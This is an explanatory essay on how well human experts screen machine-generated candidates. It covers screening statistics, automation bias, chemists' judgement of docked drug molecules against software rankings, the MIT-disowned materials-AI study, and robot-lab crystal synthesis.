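# How well human experts screen large volumes of machine-generated proposals

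## What does screening machine-generated proposals involve, and how is it measured?

Screening means going through a large number of items and deciding which to accept, which to test further and which to reject. Radiologists have long screened mammograms, and chemists have long screened libraries of compounds. In a growing number of fields, machines now supply the items. For example, a generative model proposes molecules that might bind to a disease protein, a program marks suspicious regions on a scan, and a coding agent submits changes to software. Each of these items is called a proposal, or candidate, and an expert has to accept or reject it.

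Often the machine also ranks its proposals by a score, so that the expert sees the most promising ones first, or only those above a cut-off. After the expert has decided, a test may establish the correct answer, called the ground truth. A laboratory assay shows whether the molecule binds, a biopsy shows whether the marked region was a tumour, and running the software shows whether it works. Such tests usually cost far more than an expert's review, so the expert screens the proposals first. *Scientists might be reaffirming the relevance of human oversight* (da Silva, Du and Eyal, 2026), an opinion piece on AI in laboratories, describes the aim as picking the most promising candidates before committing laboratory resources to them.

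The ground truth is rarely complete. A laboratory tests the molecules its chemists accepted and almost never the ones they rejected, so the team learns how many of its acceptances were right but not how many good molecules it rejected. A radiologist who passes a scan as clear may learn of a missed cancer only when the patient comes back ill. A security hole in software can go unnoticed for years. The ground truth can also be wrong. *Sensitivity, Specificity, and Predictive Values* explains that medical researchers used to call the definitive test a "gold standard", but many now prefer "reference standard" because they doubt how valid some of those tests are.

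The consequences of a screening error, and the chance of ever discovering it, differ greatly depending on whether the rare items are the good ones or the bad ones, though the statistics are the same in both cases. In discovery, most proposals are worthless and the reviewer looks for the few that work. Wrongly accepting a proposal wastes a test, but the test then exposes the mistake. Wrongly rejecting one loses a good candidate, though there may be others in the pile. In safety work, most proposals are fine and the reviewer looks for the few that would do harm. A false alarm causes some delay and a second look, while a missed harmful proposal goes straight into use, where it may never be caught.

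### Sensitivity, specificity, base rate and hit rate

Four numbers describe how a reviewer performs on a set of candidates. A target is whatever the reviewer is looking for, such as a working molecule in discovery or a dangerous flaw in safety. The base rate, which doctors call prevalence, is the share of all items that are targets. Sensitivity is the share of targets that the reviewer identifies, and specificity is the share of non-targets that the reviewer passes over. The hit rate is the share of selected items that prove to be targets. These terms can confuse anyone who reads across fields, because statisticians call the hit rate "precision", doctors call it "positive predictive value", and psychologists use "hit rate" to mean sensitivity.

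Suppose a machine produces 10,000 candidate molecules, of which 1% are good. A chemist screens them with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity, which would be excellent in most fields. The chemist accepts 90 of the 100 good molecules, but also 10% of the 9,900 bad ones, or 990. Of the 1,080 molecules that go to the laboratory, 90 are good, a hit rate of 8.3%.

If the machine improves so that 10% of its candidates are good, and the chemist's skill stays the same, the chemist accepts 900 of the 1,000 good molecules and 900 of the 9,000 bad ones. The hit rate is then 50%.

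The general formula, which Monaghan, Rahman and colleagues (2021), in *Foundational Statistical Principles in Medical Research*, set out for medical tests, is

hit rate = (sensitivity × base rate) ÷ [sensitivity × base rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − base rate)].

When targets are rare, the second term in the denominator is much larger than the first. At a 1% base rate, raising the chemist's sensitivity from 90% to 100% would lift the hit rate only from 8.3% to 9.2%. To reach a 50% hit rate, the chemist would need a specificity of about 99.1%, which means wrongly accepting fewer than one bad molecule in a hundred. Many real base rates are even lower. Breast screening in North America finds three or four cancers for every 1,000 women, according to *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception*. At that rate, a reader with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity would have a hit rate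 of around 3%.

Screening can be useful even when the hit rate is low. In the first example, the chemist raised the share of good molecules from one in a hundred to one in twelve, which made each laboratory test about eight times as productive. Whether that is worth a chemist's time depends on what each test costs. Comparing a hit rate with the base rate can also show that a positive result adds little information. Monaghan and colleagues describe a blood-based measure for prostate cancer, applied to 2,162 men who had all had biopsies. At the chosen cut-off, the measure detected 489 of 499 significant cancers, a sensitivity of 98%, but it also flagged 1,400 of the 1,663 men without one. The hit rate was 26%, and 23% of the men had a significant cancer to begin with, so a positive result barely changed a patient's estimated risk. The test was useful for the 273 men it cleared, of whom only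 10 had a significant cancer.

Accuracy, the percentage of decisions that were right, is misleading when targets are rare. The chemist with the 1% pile is right 90% of the time. Someone who rejected all 10,000 molecules without reading them would be right 99% of the time but would find none of the targets.

Hit rates are also a poor way to compare experts who screened different sets of proposals. *How to Ease the Pain of Taking a Diagnostic Point of Care Test to the Market* describes a test with 90% sensitivity and 80% specificity, which has a hit rate of 82% where half the people have the condition and 19% where 5% do. It concludes that two tests can't be fairly compared by their hit rates unless the populations had the same prevalence. Similarly, if one team of chemists reports a hit rate of 40% and another 10%, the first team may have better judgement, or its machine may have generated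 a larger share of good proposals.

### Telling items apart and deciding when to say yes

Signal detection theory explains how two reviewers can have quite different sensitivity and specificity yet be equally good at screening. Engineers developed the theory in the 1950s to pick electronic signals out of noise, and psychologists then applied it to human yes-or-no decisions.

The theory treats the evidence about each item as a single quantity that runs from weak to strong. Targets tend to produce stronger evidence than non-targets, but the two ranges overlap. Swets, Dawes and Monahan (2000), in *Psychological Science Can Improve Diagnostic Decisions*, illustrate this with eye pressure, which tends to be high in glaucoma. In their simplified picture, healthy eyes have readings from 0 to 40 and diseased eyes from 10 to 50, so a reading between 10 and 40 could come from either. A doctor who has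 only the pressure reading cannot avoid errors in that range, however careful they are.

The doctor can choose the threshold, the reading above which the answer is yes. Lowering it catches more disease but causes more false alarms. Moving the threshold doesn't change how much the two groups overlap, so the theory measures two separate components of performance. Discriminability, written d′ ("d-prime"), is the distance between the average target and the average non-target, in units of the standard deviation of the evidence. The criterion, written c, describes where the reviewer has put the threshold. Psychologists often call d′ "sensitivity", a term also used for the share of targets found.

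If the evidence in both groups follows a normal, bell-shaped curve of equal width, anyone can calculate d′ from a reviewer's results:

d′ = z(sensitivity) − z(1 − specificity),

where z converts a proportion into standard deviations from the mean. The chemist with 90% on both measures has a d′ of 1.28 + 1.28, or about 2.56. Holding d′ there and moving only the threshold gives the following results for the pile of 10,000 molecules with 100 good ones.

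| Threshold | Good accepted | Good missed | Bad accepted | Hit rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 59 | 41 | 99 | 37% |
| Middle | 90 | 10 | 990 | 8.3% |
| Lax | 99 | 1 | about 4,020 | 2.4% |

The chemist is equally able to tell good molecules from bad ones in every row. But the strict chemist would seem more than four times as good as the middle one to a manager who looked only at the hit rate, and the lax chemist would seem best if the manager counted only missed molecules.

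Which row is best depends on how much harm each kind of error does. In an example from Swets and colleagues, a radiologist who acts whenever the probability of breast cancer exceeds 5% might detect 80% of the cancers and raise false alarms in 20% of the healthy women. Lowering the threshold to 2% might increase detection to 95% and false alarms to 50%. In a group of 10,000 women with 100 cancers, the radiologist would then find 15 more cancers and raise 2,970 more false alarms, or 198 for each extra cancer.

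The best threshold depends on how harmful a miss is compared with a false alarm. Let F be the harm from a false alarm, M the harm from a miss, and p the probability that an item is a target. Saying yes does less harm on average when pM is greater than (1 − p)F, that is, when p exceeds F ÷ (F + M). A threshold of 5% therefore makes sense if a miss is 19 times as bad as a false alarm, and one of 2% if it is 49 times as bad. In discovery, M is the value of a lost candidate, and a high threshold may be right when tests are expensive and other candidates are plentiful. For a flaw that could bring down a hospital's computers, M is enormous, so the threshold should be very low, even though this produces many false alarms.

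Better images or an additional test can raise d′ by making the two groups easier to tell apart, while an instruction to "be more careful" may only move the threshold. A threshold that drifts from hour to hour also makes screening worse, because the reviewer treats identical items differently, which has the same effect as extra noise in the evidence.

Expectations also move the threshold. People tend to miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, which is called the prevalence effect. Monaghan and colleagues treat sensitivity and specificity as more or less fixed properties of a test, which is reasonable for a blood test with a set cut-off but less so for human judgement. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) pooled 62 comparisons from 29 publications and found a large shift towards saying "no target" when targets were rare, with no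 reliable change in d′. The size of the shift is somewhat uncertain, since the smaller studies tended to report more extreme results. If the costs stay the same, a shift in this direction is optimal, because the same evidence leaves a lower probability that an item is a target when targets are rarer. But where a miss is a cancer or a security hole, an adjustment that reduces the total number of errors may be the wrong one. The worked example above is also too optimistic, because a real chemist who moved from the 10% pile to the 1% pile would probably not keep a sensitivity of 90%.

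### What the machine's advice does to the reviewer

In practice, the reviewer sees the machine's score or mark alongside the item's own evidence, and it affects the judgement. Automation bias means giving a machine's output more weight than its reliability warrants. In *Automation*, a report on experiments for NASA, Skitka distinguishes two kinds of resulting error. People make a commission error when they follow a wrong directive without checking it or despite contradictory information. They make an omission error when they fail to notice a problem because the machine did not flag it.

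One of Skitka's experiments shows both. Eighty students worked at a flight simulator, keeping a symbol on a moving target while they watched a map and a set of gauges. Half had an automated aid that announced events and recommended what to do. They knew that the aid could err and that the gauges never did. Over 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave a wrong directive on another six. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, compared with 0.18 for students without it. They also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong directives. Yet they did better overall, with about 89 correct responses out of 100 compared with 84, because the aid helped them on the other 88 events.

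That pattern makes automation bias hard to see from averages. The aid improved the total but made people worse in the cases where a human check was supposed to be useful. Overestimating the aid doesn't explain this, because the students guessed that it was about 82% reliable when the true figure was 94%. They were undergraduates doing several things at once, and an expert with one scan and no hurry might do better. But *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* studied a task much closer to expert screening and found that prescribing errors fell by 58.8% when software gave correct alerts and rose by 86.6% when it was wrong. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review of earlier research, found that complacency, the failure to keep checking an automated system while busy with other tasks, affects experts as well as novices and that simple practice does not cure it.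 Later experiments gave radiologists deliberately wrong AI suggestions.

The general worry predates these studies and goes back to Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a paper about control rooms in process plants, with some examples from the flight deck. Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, described designers who consider human operators unreliable and try to remove them. These designers automate whatever they can and leave the operator "an arbitrary collection of tasks", regardless of whether people are good at them. The main task is watching the automatic system and stepping in when it fails.

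Bainbridge gave several reasons why people are badly placed to do this. The first is the vigilance decrement, which means that people detect less the longer they spend on a monitoring task. Bainbridge cited laboratory work from around 1950 as showing that even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective watch for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. This applies only partly to screening. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* points out that observers in the classic vigilance experiments looked for signals that came and went, whereas a radiologist's image stays on the screen until the radiologist moves on.

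Another problem is deskilling, in which people lose an ability because a machine now exercises it. Operators who have only watched for years may have lost the skills they need, yet they must take over when something unusual goes wrong. Bainbridge feared that the automated plants of the day depended on the skills of former manual operators, which the next generation would never acquire. Da Silva and colleagues apply the same argument to automated laboratories, where young scientists may never develop the feel for instruments and materials that helps older colleagues recognize when to doubt a result. They argue by analogy, and their claim needs evidence from laboratories.

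Bainbridge's most serious objection is that if a company installs a computer because it decides better than the operator, the operator has little basis for overruling it and can judge only whether its decisions look acceptable. "The human monitor has been given an impossible task," Bainbridge wrote. Thirty years later, *The ironies of automation still going strong at 30* reviewed the problem and found that the ironies remained, although technology had become faster and more reliable.

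An expert screening a list of molecules has some advantages over Bainbridge's operator. The expert can take time over the list, while the operator has to keep up with a running chemical reactor, and laboratory tests can settle some disagreements between chemist and machine. But the expert faces the same difficulty as the operator when proposals arrive faster than anyone can examine them, or when no independent test exists. Checking also adds work. Bainbridge mentions a 1980 study in which computer assistance made overall performance worse because the operators still made the decisions themselves and also had to check the computer. Bainbridge concluded that if people are to monitor a computer's decisions in detail, the computer has to make them by methods, and at a speed, that people can follow, even when that is not the most efficient way to run it.

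## Do chemists pick better drug candidates than the computer's own ranking?

Most drugs work by attaching to a protein in the body and changing what it does. To find such a molecule, chemists often begin with docking. The software uses a three-dimensional structure of the protein and tries each virtual molecule in thousands of positions and shapes in a pocket on the protein's surface. It scores the best fit by estimating the binding energy from the electrical attraction between molecule and protein, the contact between their atoms, and the energy needed to pull the molecule out of water. Chemists then look through the best-scoring molecules and decide which ones to have made and tested.

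The lists have become enormous because suppliers now sell molecules they haven't made yet. Enamine, in Kyiv, for example, uses a computer to work out what it could make from its stock of ingredients by well-known reactions, and makes a molecule only when someone orders it. In 2016 a laboratory could choose from about 3.5 million molecules. By 2026 the catalogues listed close to 100 billion (Mailhot, Holland and colleagues, 2026, *Chemical Distance-Based Acceleration of Large Library Docking with ChemSTEP*).

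Rachman, Iliopoulos-Tsoutsouvas and colleagues (2026), in *Library docking for Cannabinoid-2 Receptor ligands*, docked 2.6 billion molecules to find ones that bind to the receptor. Software filters and a score cut-off reduced these to 75,003, and grouping similar molecules left 4,839 clusters. Chemists inspected the clusters by eye and chose 327 molecules. The supplier made 290 of them, and 49 bound to the receptor well enough to count as hits, a hit rate of 17%. At half a minute per cluster, inspecting every cluster once would take a chemist about 40 hours. To find out whether that time is well spent, researchers have to test the chemists' picks alongside molecules chosen by score alone from the same part of the list.

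### The comparison on the D4 receptor

In 2019 a group around Brian Shoichet and John Irwin at the University of California, San Francisco, published a test comparing human picks with the computer's ranking. The group used docking software to score how well 138 million molecules would fit the D4 dopamine receptor, a protein on brain cells. The researchers then picked 124 molecules by eye from the 1,000 top-ranking clusters, preferring those that made favourable and varied contacts with the protein without bending into a strained shape. They also took 114 molecules from the same ranks by score alone, and put both sets through the same binding test.

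Chemists express how tightly a molecule binds as a concentration, and a lower concentration means tighter binding. A value below one micromolar (a millionth of a mole per litre) is a good result for a molecule from a first screen.

| | Picked by eye | Picked by score alone |
|---|---|---|
| Molecules tested | 124 | 114 |
| Molecules that bound | 32 (26%) | 26 (23%) |
| Bound below one micromolar | 14 | 7 |
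| As a share of those that bound | 44% | 27% |
| As a share of those tested | 11% | 6% |

The hit rates for molecules picked by hand and by the computer's ranking were practically the same, which surprised the researchers. They did report that the hand-picked binders were typically tighter, with 14 of 32 (44%) binding tightly against 7 of 26 (27%) of the computer's. But counts this small can't rule out luck. If the method of picking made no difference, a gap at least this wide in either direction would appear about 27% of the time, by Fisher's exact test. As a share of all the molecules tested, tight binders made up 11% of the hand-picked group and 6% of the computer's, a difference that is also within the range of chance.

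The difference may still be real. If it is, a team that inspects its shortlist gets nearly twice as many tight binders for the same number of tests, which would easily justify a week of a chemist's time. But an experiment would need about 120 binders in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference between 44% and 27%. At a hit rate of 24%, finding that many binders means testing about 500 molecules from each method.

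The group also noted that a disproportionate number of the most potent agonists (molecules that switch the receptor on) came from the hand-picked set. One of them worked at 180 picomolar, or 180 trillionths of a mole per litre. However, the group reported this kind of activity for 22 hand-picked molecules and only 7 score-picked ones, so the hand-picked set had about three times as many chances to include a very potent one. Nineteen molecules were on both lists, which also makes the comparison slightly less clear.

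The D4 experiment measures what chemists add to a shortlist that the software has already drawn up, and the software's ranking had already produced most of the improvement over random selection. The group tested molecules from throughout the ranking, which few teams do. The share that bound was 22% to 26% among the best-scoring molecules, 12% in the middle of the range and zero at the bottom. From this curve, the group estimated that the library contained about 453,000 binders, though the true number could be anywhere from 188,000 to a million. The estimate amounts to about 0.3% of the library, so the hit rate at the top of the ranking was some 70 times that of a random sample.

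Within the top ranks, though, a molecule with one of the very best scores was no more likely to bind than one a little further down, so picking by score was much like picking from the shortlist at random. The chemists did hardly better. They had passed over most of the 114 molecules picked by score, yet almost as many of those 114 bound as of the chemists' own picks. If the 114 are typical of the rest of the shortlist, the chemists accepted about 14% of the binders and 12% of the non-binders. This gives a d′ of about 0.1, compared with 2.56 for the imaginary chemist with 90% sensitivity and specificity, although the numbers are small enough that a d′ of 0.4 would also fit.

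The same researchers were much better at judging the list as a whole. Before any testing, four of them graded 440 docked molecules from across the scoring range, and the group used the grades to estimate that about 20% of the best-scoring molecules would bind. In the tests, 24% did.

The D4 comparison covered only one receptor, and the pickers were specialists who had worked for years with the docking program they were checking. Its groups may also have been too small. For *The impact of library size and scale of testing on virtual screening* (2025), chemists docked 1.7 billion molecules against AmpC β-lactamase, a bacterial enzyme that breaks down penicillin-like antibiotics, and tested 1,521 of them. When they drew smaller samples from their results, the hit rate settled only once a sample contained several hundred molecules. Both groups in the D4 comparison were smaller than that, which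 suggests caution about its result.

Chemists picked some of the 1,521 molecules by hand, and some were picked by score alone. *Virtual screening. Validated*, a commentary on the work, mentions both methods but gives only a combined hit rate, 22.4%. Separate hit rates from an experiment of this size would be better evidence of the value of inspection than the D4 counts, provided that both methods were applied to molecules of the same ranks.

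The commentary shows how strongly the library affects the hit rate. An earlier screen of 99 million molecules against the same enzyme found 5 inhibitors among 44 molecules tested, or 11.4%. For 44 molecules from the larger screen, the hit rate was 47.7%. On D4, by comparison, inspection raised the hit rate from 23% to 26% at most.

### Scoring errors at the top of the list

Larger libraries contain more good molecules, but they also put more mistakes at the top of the ranking. A docking score is an approximation, and its errors inflate the scores of a few molecules, which can then outrank every real binder. The program may leave out the energy a molecule needs to bend into the right shape, or underestimate the energy needed to pull it out of water. It may also start from the wrong tautomer, a form of the molecule with a hydrogen atom in the wrong place.

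Suppose that one molecule in 100,000 is an artefact of this kind. A library of a million then contains 10 of them, and a team that tests the top 100 wastes a tenth of its tests. At the same rate, a library of a billion contains 10,000 artefacts, enough to fill the top 100 many times over, and the team can still test only 100 molecules.

When the San Francisco group docked 1.3 billion molecules against another protein, the sigma-2 receptor, artefacts filled the top of the ranking. More than 98% of the top 100 molecules had the wrong tautomer, but such errors had almost disappeared by rank 100,000. In the experience of Mailhot and colleagues, from the same group, artefacts begin to appear in the top millionth of a library, while the hit rate is highest at around the top hundred-thousandth. One remedy is therefore to order some molecules from lower in the ranking. In a simulation, picking 20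 molecules from each of five bands of the ranking, down to the millionth place, reduced the share of artefacts from 100% to between 25% and 50%.

Another remedy is to have a chemist inspect the docked molecules. An experienced chemist can see that a ring has twisted out of its usual shape, or that a part of the molecule that needs a hydrogen bond has nothing to bond with. Errors in the atomic charges or the water penalty are harder to spot in a picture. *The essential roles of chemistry in high-throughput screening triage* argues that academic screening has too few people with a chemist's training, and that many published discoveries are probably artefacts or molecules that bind to almost anything.

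Some false hits can only be detected in the laboratory. Certain molecules clump into tiny particles that interfere with the test, which makes the molecules look like successful drugs. In a smaller screen of 7 million molecules, Rachman and colleagues chose 34 by eye, and eight seemed to bind. They shone light through the samples and found that two of the eight were forming particles.

Software now does much of the routine checking. In the latest β-lactamase campaign, 50,165 molecules passed the score threshold. A program removed those with too many unpaired hydrogen-bonding groups, leaving 46,746, and clustering reduced these to 6,941. After a further filter for novelty, chemists inspected the remaining molecules and ordered 303. The supplier made 241, of which 106 inhibited the enzyme by a generous standard, a hit rate of 44%. Of those 106, 24 worked below 10 micromolar. Because Mailhot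 and colleagues tested no molecules that had skipped inspection, the chemists' contribution can't be separated from that of the score and the filters. In 2024 chemists also tried rescoring top-ranked molecules with slower, more exact physical calculations. In retrospective studies of nine proteins, this moved non-binders down the list and left the true binders roughly in place.

Filters also reflect the beliefs of the people who write them. Rachman and colleagues wanted molecules that turn the cannabinoid receptor down, so they docked candidates against its inactive form and kept those that came close to a part of the protein that acts as its switch. Of the ten best compounds, three turned the receptor down and five turned it up, including the most potent one.

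### How far chemists agree

If chemists can recognise a promising molecule, they should tend to choose the same ones. In *Inside the Mind of a Medicinal Chemist*, Kutchukian, Vasilyeva and colleagues (2012) asked 19 medicinal chemists which of about 4,000 fragments (small molecules used as starting points for larger drugs) they would be willing to develop. At least three quarters of the chemists agreed on only 8% of the fragments, rejecting 7% and accepting 1%.

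The chemists accepted 45% of the fragments on average, but individual rates ranged from 7% to 97%. Much of this variation came from differences in threshold. Those who said they were selecting only the best fragments accepted 13% on average, while those who said they were excluding only the worst accepted 61%. The number of molecules that pass a company's review could therefore depend heavily on which chemist does it.

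If 19 chemists each accepted 45% of the fragments at random, 15 or more would still agree on about 3% of them. The observed 8% is higher, but not by much. Nearly all of the chance agreement would be on rejections, because each chemist rejects slightly more than half of the fragments. This explains part of the imbalance that led Kutchukian and colleagues to conclude that chemists agree more on what is bad than on what is good. They also have other evidence for this conclusion. The seven chemists who agreed most with the group shared more rejections than seven chemists chosen at random, but no more acceptances.

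The chemists were not especially consistent with themselves either. The researchers included 227 fragments in more than one batch and compared each chemist's first and second decisions on a scale from 0 (no similarity) to 1 (identical). The average similarity was 0.52, compared with 0.28 between two different chemists.

The researchers trained statistical models to predict each chemist's choices from 14 properties of the compounds, such as size, polarity and the arrangement of rings. One or two properties were enough to predict the choices of almost every chemist. The chemists said they had used about eight, and the ones they named had no systematic relation to the ones that predicted their choices. One chemist selected mainly by size but did not mention it. Tests on simulated reviewers showed that the method could detect at least four properties, so the low number is probably not a fault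 of the models.

Relying on one or two properties isn't necessarily a mistake, since Kutchukian and colleagues cite research in which simple rules predicted new cases better than complicated ones. The gap between how chemists choose and how they say they choose is more troubling for a company that depends on their review, because colleagues can't question a reason the reviewer isn't aware of. Chemists who relied on the same property also often had opposite preferences about it. The largest group relied most on ring structure, but one chemist liked certain fused rings that another disliked.

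*Assessment of the Consistency of Medicinal Chemists in Reviewing Sets of Compounds* (Lajiness, Maggiora and Shanmugasundaram, 2004) describes an earlier experiment in a real purchasing programme at the drug company Pharmacia. Thirteen chemists reviewed lists of about 2,000 compounds and rejected any they considered undesirable. Without telling them, the researchers had added to every list the same 250 compounds, which a very experienced senior chemist had already rejected. Of the compounds that one chemist rejected, another rejected only 24%, according to *Estimation of synthetic accessibility score of drug-like molecules based on molecular complexity* (Ertl and Schuffenhauer, 2009).

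How poor a 24% overlap is depends on how many compounds the chemists rejected overall. Someone who rejects 10% of a list at random will, on average, reject 10% of whatever a colleague rejected, so a 24% overlap would be more than twice what chance produces. For someone who rejects 24% of the list, the same overlap would mean no agreement beyond chance. The overlap also implies that, unless the reviewers agreed less than chance would predict, a typical reviewer can't have rejected much more than a quarter of the 250 compounds, all of which the senior chemist had rejected.

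A chemist's decision to remove a compound is hard to reverse, and Lajiness and colleagues point out that it effectively removes similar compounds from consideration too.

### Agreement without a threshold

Reviewers who give yes-or-no answers can seem to have different tastes when they differ only in how strict they are. In *Extracting medicinal chemistry intuition via preference machine learning*, Choung, Vianello and colleagues (2023) avoided this problem by showing chemists at Novartis two molecules at a time and asking which they preferred, since a strict chemist and a lenient one can give the same answer to that question.

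The researchers measured agreement with kappa, a statistic that allows for chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement).

Kappa is 1 when people always agree and 0 when they agree as often as they would by chance. If people choose between two options equally often, they agree by chance 50% of the time. Two chemists who agree on 70% of the pairs then have a kappa of (0.70 − 0.50) ÷ 0.50, or 0.40.

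That was the kappa between chemists in the first trial round, and in the second it was 0.32, which would correspond to agreement on 66% of pairs. When the same chemist saw a pair again, kappa averaged about 0.6 in both rounds. So chemists still disagreed without the threshold. Choung and colleagues suggest that chemists fell back on personal experience when neither molecule was clearly better.

Individual chemists repeated their earlier choice on 79% to 100% of the pairs they saw twice. They look less consistent when measured by kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance. One chemist who repeated 92% of their choices had a kappa of only 0.69.

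If chemists sometimes reverse their own decisions a few hours or weeks later, even two chemists with the same preferences would sometimes disagree.

Chemists often agree more when the question is more concrete. Ertl and Schuffenhauer asked nine experienced Novartis chemists to score 40 molecules from 1 to 10 for how hard they would be to make. On average, one chemist's scores accounted for 72% of the variation in another's. The chemists agreed most about very simple and very complex molecules. For molecules in between, some pairs of scores differed by six points or more.

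### What averaging can do

Because much of the disagreement is peculiar to each person, averaging several chemists' ratings removes some of it. Suppose that each rating consists of a part that all chemists share and a part that belongs to one chemist alone. In the average of k ratings, the shared part stays the same, while the variance of the individual part falls to one kth. If r is the average correlation between two chemists, the Spearman-Brown formula gives the reliability of the average:

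pooled reliability = k × r ÷ [1 + (k − 1) × r].

Ertl and Schuffenhauer describe an experiment by Takaoka and colleagues in which five chemists sorted 3,980 molecules into easy, possible and hard to make. The average correlation between two of them was 0.46. For all five together, the formula gives 2.30 ÷ 2.84, or about 0.81. Two chemists would reach 0.63 and ten would reach 0.89, so most of the benefit comes from the first few. (Kutchukian and colleagues quote the same range of figures, apparently from the same experiment, as squared correlations for a different question. On that reading r would be about 0.68 and the pooled reliability 0.91.)

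Getting five opinions on each of the 4,839 clusters in the cannabinoid search would take 200 hours of inspection, compared with 40 for one opinion each. A team could save time by seeking extra opinions only on the doubtful molecules, since chemists tend to agree about the best and worst ones.

A formula can sometimes stand in for the panel. Ertl and Schuffenhauer wrote a program that estimates how hard a molecule is to make, based on how common its parts are among a million known molecules and how complex its structure is. The program's scores accounted for 89% of the variation in the nine chemists' average scores. One chemist's scores typically accounted for less of the variation in another's. The program can process 100,000 molecules in about three minutes. The comparison involved only 40 molecules, and some were easy cases because they were very small or very large. For medium-sized molecules,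 the figure was 80%.

A pooled reliability of 0.81 means that a second panel of five similar chemists would produce much the same ratings. It doesn't mean that the ratings are right, because averaging preserves any prejudice that the chemists share. If each chemist's ratings have a correlation of v with the truth, the average of k chemists has a correlation of

v × √(k ÷ [1 + (k − 1) × r]).

With five chemists and r at 0.46, the panel's correlation with the truth is 1.33 times v. Adding more chemists could not raise it above 1.47 times v. If each of the five had a correlation of 0.2 with the truth, the panel would reach 0.27. If each had a correlation of zero, the panel's would also be zero.

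### Why agreement is not accuracy

Chemists can disagree without any of them being wrong. Companies have often developed several different drugs for the same protein, and Kutchukian and colleagues suggest that chemists may choose starting points that suit their own skills. They did not test the selected fragments in the laboratory, so their experiment can't show whether a chemist who accepted 7% of them had better judgement than one who accepted 97%.

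Chemists can also agree with each other and be wrong. The chemist and columnist Derek Lowe (2015) wrote that chemists reject some structures for good reasons and others only because they don't recognise them, and admitted that he had done so too. His best example is metformin, one of the best-selling drugs, which is a small, odd-looking molecule full of nitrogen, from a class that few chemists have explored.

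The new libraries contain unfamiliar structures. The molecules that laboratories used to keep in stock were often similar to natural substances or existing drugs, and many chemists, including the San Francisco group, believed that this similarity was one reason why screening worked. The group later compared a library of 3 billion make-on-demand molecules with the old stock and found that near-copies of natural substances and drugs made up a 19,000 times smaller share of the new library. Among the molecules the group had tested in five docking campaigns, those that bound to their protein were no more similar to natural substances or drugs than the tested molecules in general. A preference for familiar-looking molecules would therefore not have helped a chemist find binders in these campaigns. Familiarity might still help later, for instance if the body absorbs such molecules more easily.

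The same difficulty affects software that learns from chemists. Choung and colleagues later collected more than 5,000 choices from 35 chemists and trained a model to predict which of two molecules they would prefer. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the model reached about 0.74 and was still improving when the last of the data was added. Its scores separated approved drugs from a random sample of molecules that a program had generated by systematically combining atoms, partly because the drugs were larger. The model gives some of its worst ratings to molecules with phenols or free acids, two common chemical groups. Yet β-lactamase binds almost only negatively charged molecules, and the most potent inhibitors in the last two large screens contain a phenolate, the charged form of a phenol. A team that had used chemists' general preferences to shorten the candidate lists in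 those screens might have discarded these inhibitors. The preferences could still be sensible, because a drug must also survive in the body and avoid harming the patient, and the test of how tightly a molecule binds to an enzyme in a dish doesn't measure either.

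## Can scientists tell which AI-proposed materials are worth making?

For the D4 receptor, the chemists' picks did little better than molecules taken directly from the computer's ranking. The most often cited study of the same question in materials science reported a much larger role for expert judgement, but the university where its author was a doctoral student has disowned it.

*Artificial Intelligence, Scientific Discovery, and Product Innovation* (Toner-Rodgers, 2024) describes a trial at a large American company that supposedly gave 1,018 scientists access to an AI tool for discovering materials, in random order. MIT said in 2025 that it had no confidence in the paper's data or findings. According to the paper, scientists with the tool discovered 44% more materials and filed 39% more patents. The paper also reports that the tool did 57% of the work of generating ideas, so scientists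 spent more of their time judging its candidates. In its account, the best scientists recognised promising candidates and nearly doubled their output, while others wasted resources testing false positives, and the bottom third gained little.

None of these figures can count as evidence. In *Assuring an accurate research record* (May 2025), MIT announced that it had "no confidence in the provenance, reliability or validity of the data" or in the truth of the research. MIT had held a confidential review but said student privacy law prevented it from disclosing the outcome. It had directed the author to ask the preprint server arXiv to withdraw the paper. When the author did not, MIT asked arXiv to mark it as withdrawn. The economists Daron Acemoglu and David Autor, whom the paper acknowledged, said that they had taken concerns to MIT and that nobody should rely on the findings.

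On the day of MIT's announcement, a materials scientist gave reasons to doubt the paper in *AI, Materials, and Fraud, Oh My!*, a post on the blog The BS Detector. Very few American companies employ a thousand people to discover materials, and the blogger could find none that matched the paper's even spread across alloys, biomaterials and other classes. The blogger also found it odd that a company would run such a large trial and then give the data to a first-year student. Almost every result was clear and in the expected direction, which is rare in such a complex trial. The paper measured novelty by comparing the positions of atoms, and used one scale for alloys and polymers. That makes little sense, because new alloys resemble older alloys to a different degree than new polymers resemble older polymers.

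Other institutions had already referred to the paper by then. Stanford's *Instances of Scientific Misconduct* lists among them the European Central Bank and the Congressional Research Service, which both mentioned it in publications from spring 2025. It may still be true that AI turns scientists into judges of machine proposals and that it mainly helps those with the best judgement, but anyone who argues either claim needs a different source.

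### Stable, makeable and useful

The remaining evidence comes mostly from disputes about crystals, which are repeating arrangements of atoms. According to Helix (2026), most AI-generated crystals either would never form or lack desirable properties. A chemist therefore has to judge whether a proposed crystal is stable, whether anyone can make it, and whether it would be useful.

Computers are best at judging stability. Density functional theory, a method based on quantum mechanics, estimates the energy of an arrangement of atoms. Software then compares the candidate's energy with that of the lowest-energy mixture of other compounds that contains the same elements in the same proportions. If the mixture has less energy, the candidate could release energy by breaking down into it. Chemists call the difference the energy above the hull, after the boundary that the most stable compounds form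 on a graph of energy against composition. A candidate on the boundary counts as stable.

The calculation assumes a temperature of absolute zero, and it can be badly wrong. It puts lanthanum manganese oxide 0.12 electronvolts per atom above the hull, which would make it highly unstable, yet laboratories have often made the compound. Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues (2023) give this example in *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials*. They built the A-Lab, a robot laboratory at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory in California that mixes powders, heats them and analyses the products.

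The A-Lab's results show that calculated stability is a poor guide to whether a given laboratory can make a compound. According to the paper, which the team has since corrected, the robots tried to make 57 compounds on the hull or within 0.01 electronvolts of it. They made 36 and failed to make 17, and the other four results were unclear. Success had no clear relation to calculated stability. The calculation can still be useful, since the team had already excluded everything far from the hull. Docking scores had the same limitation among the top-ranked molecules.

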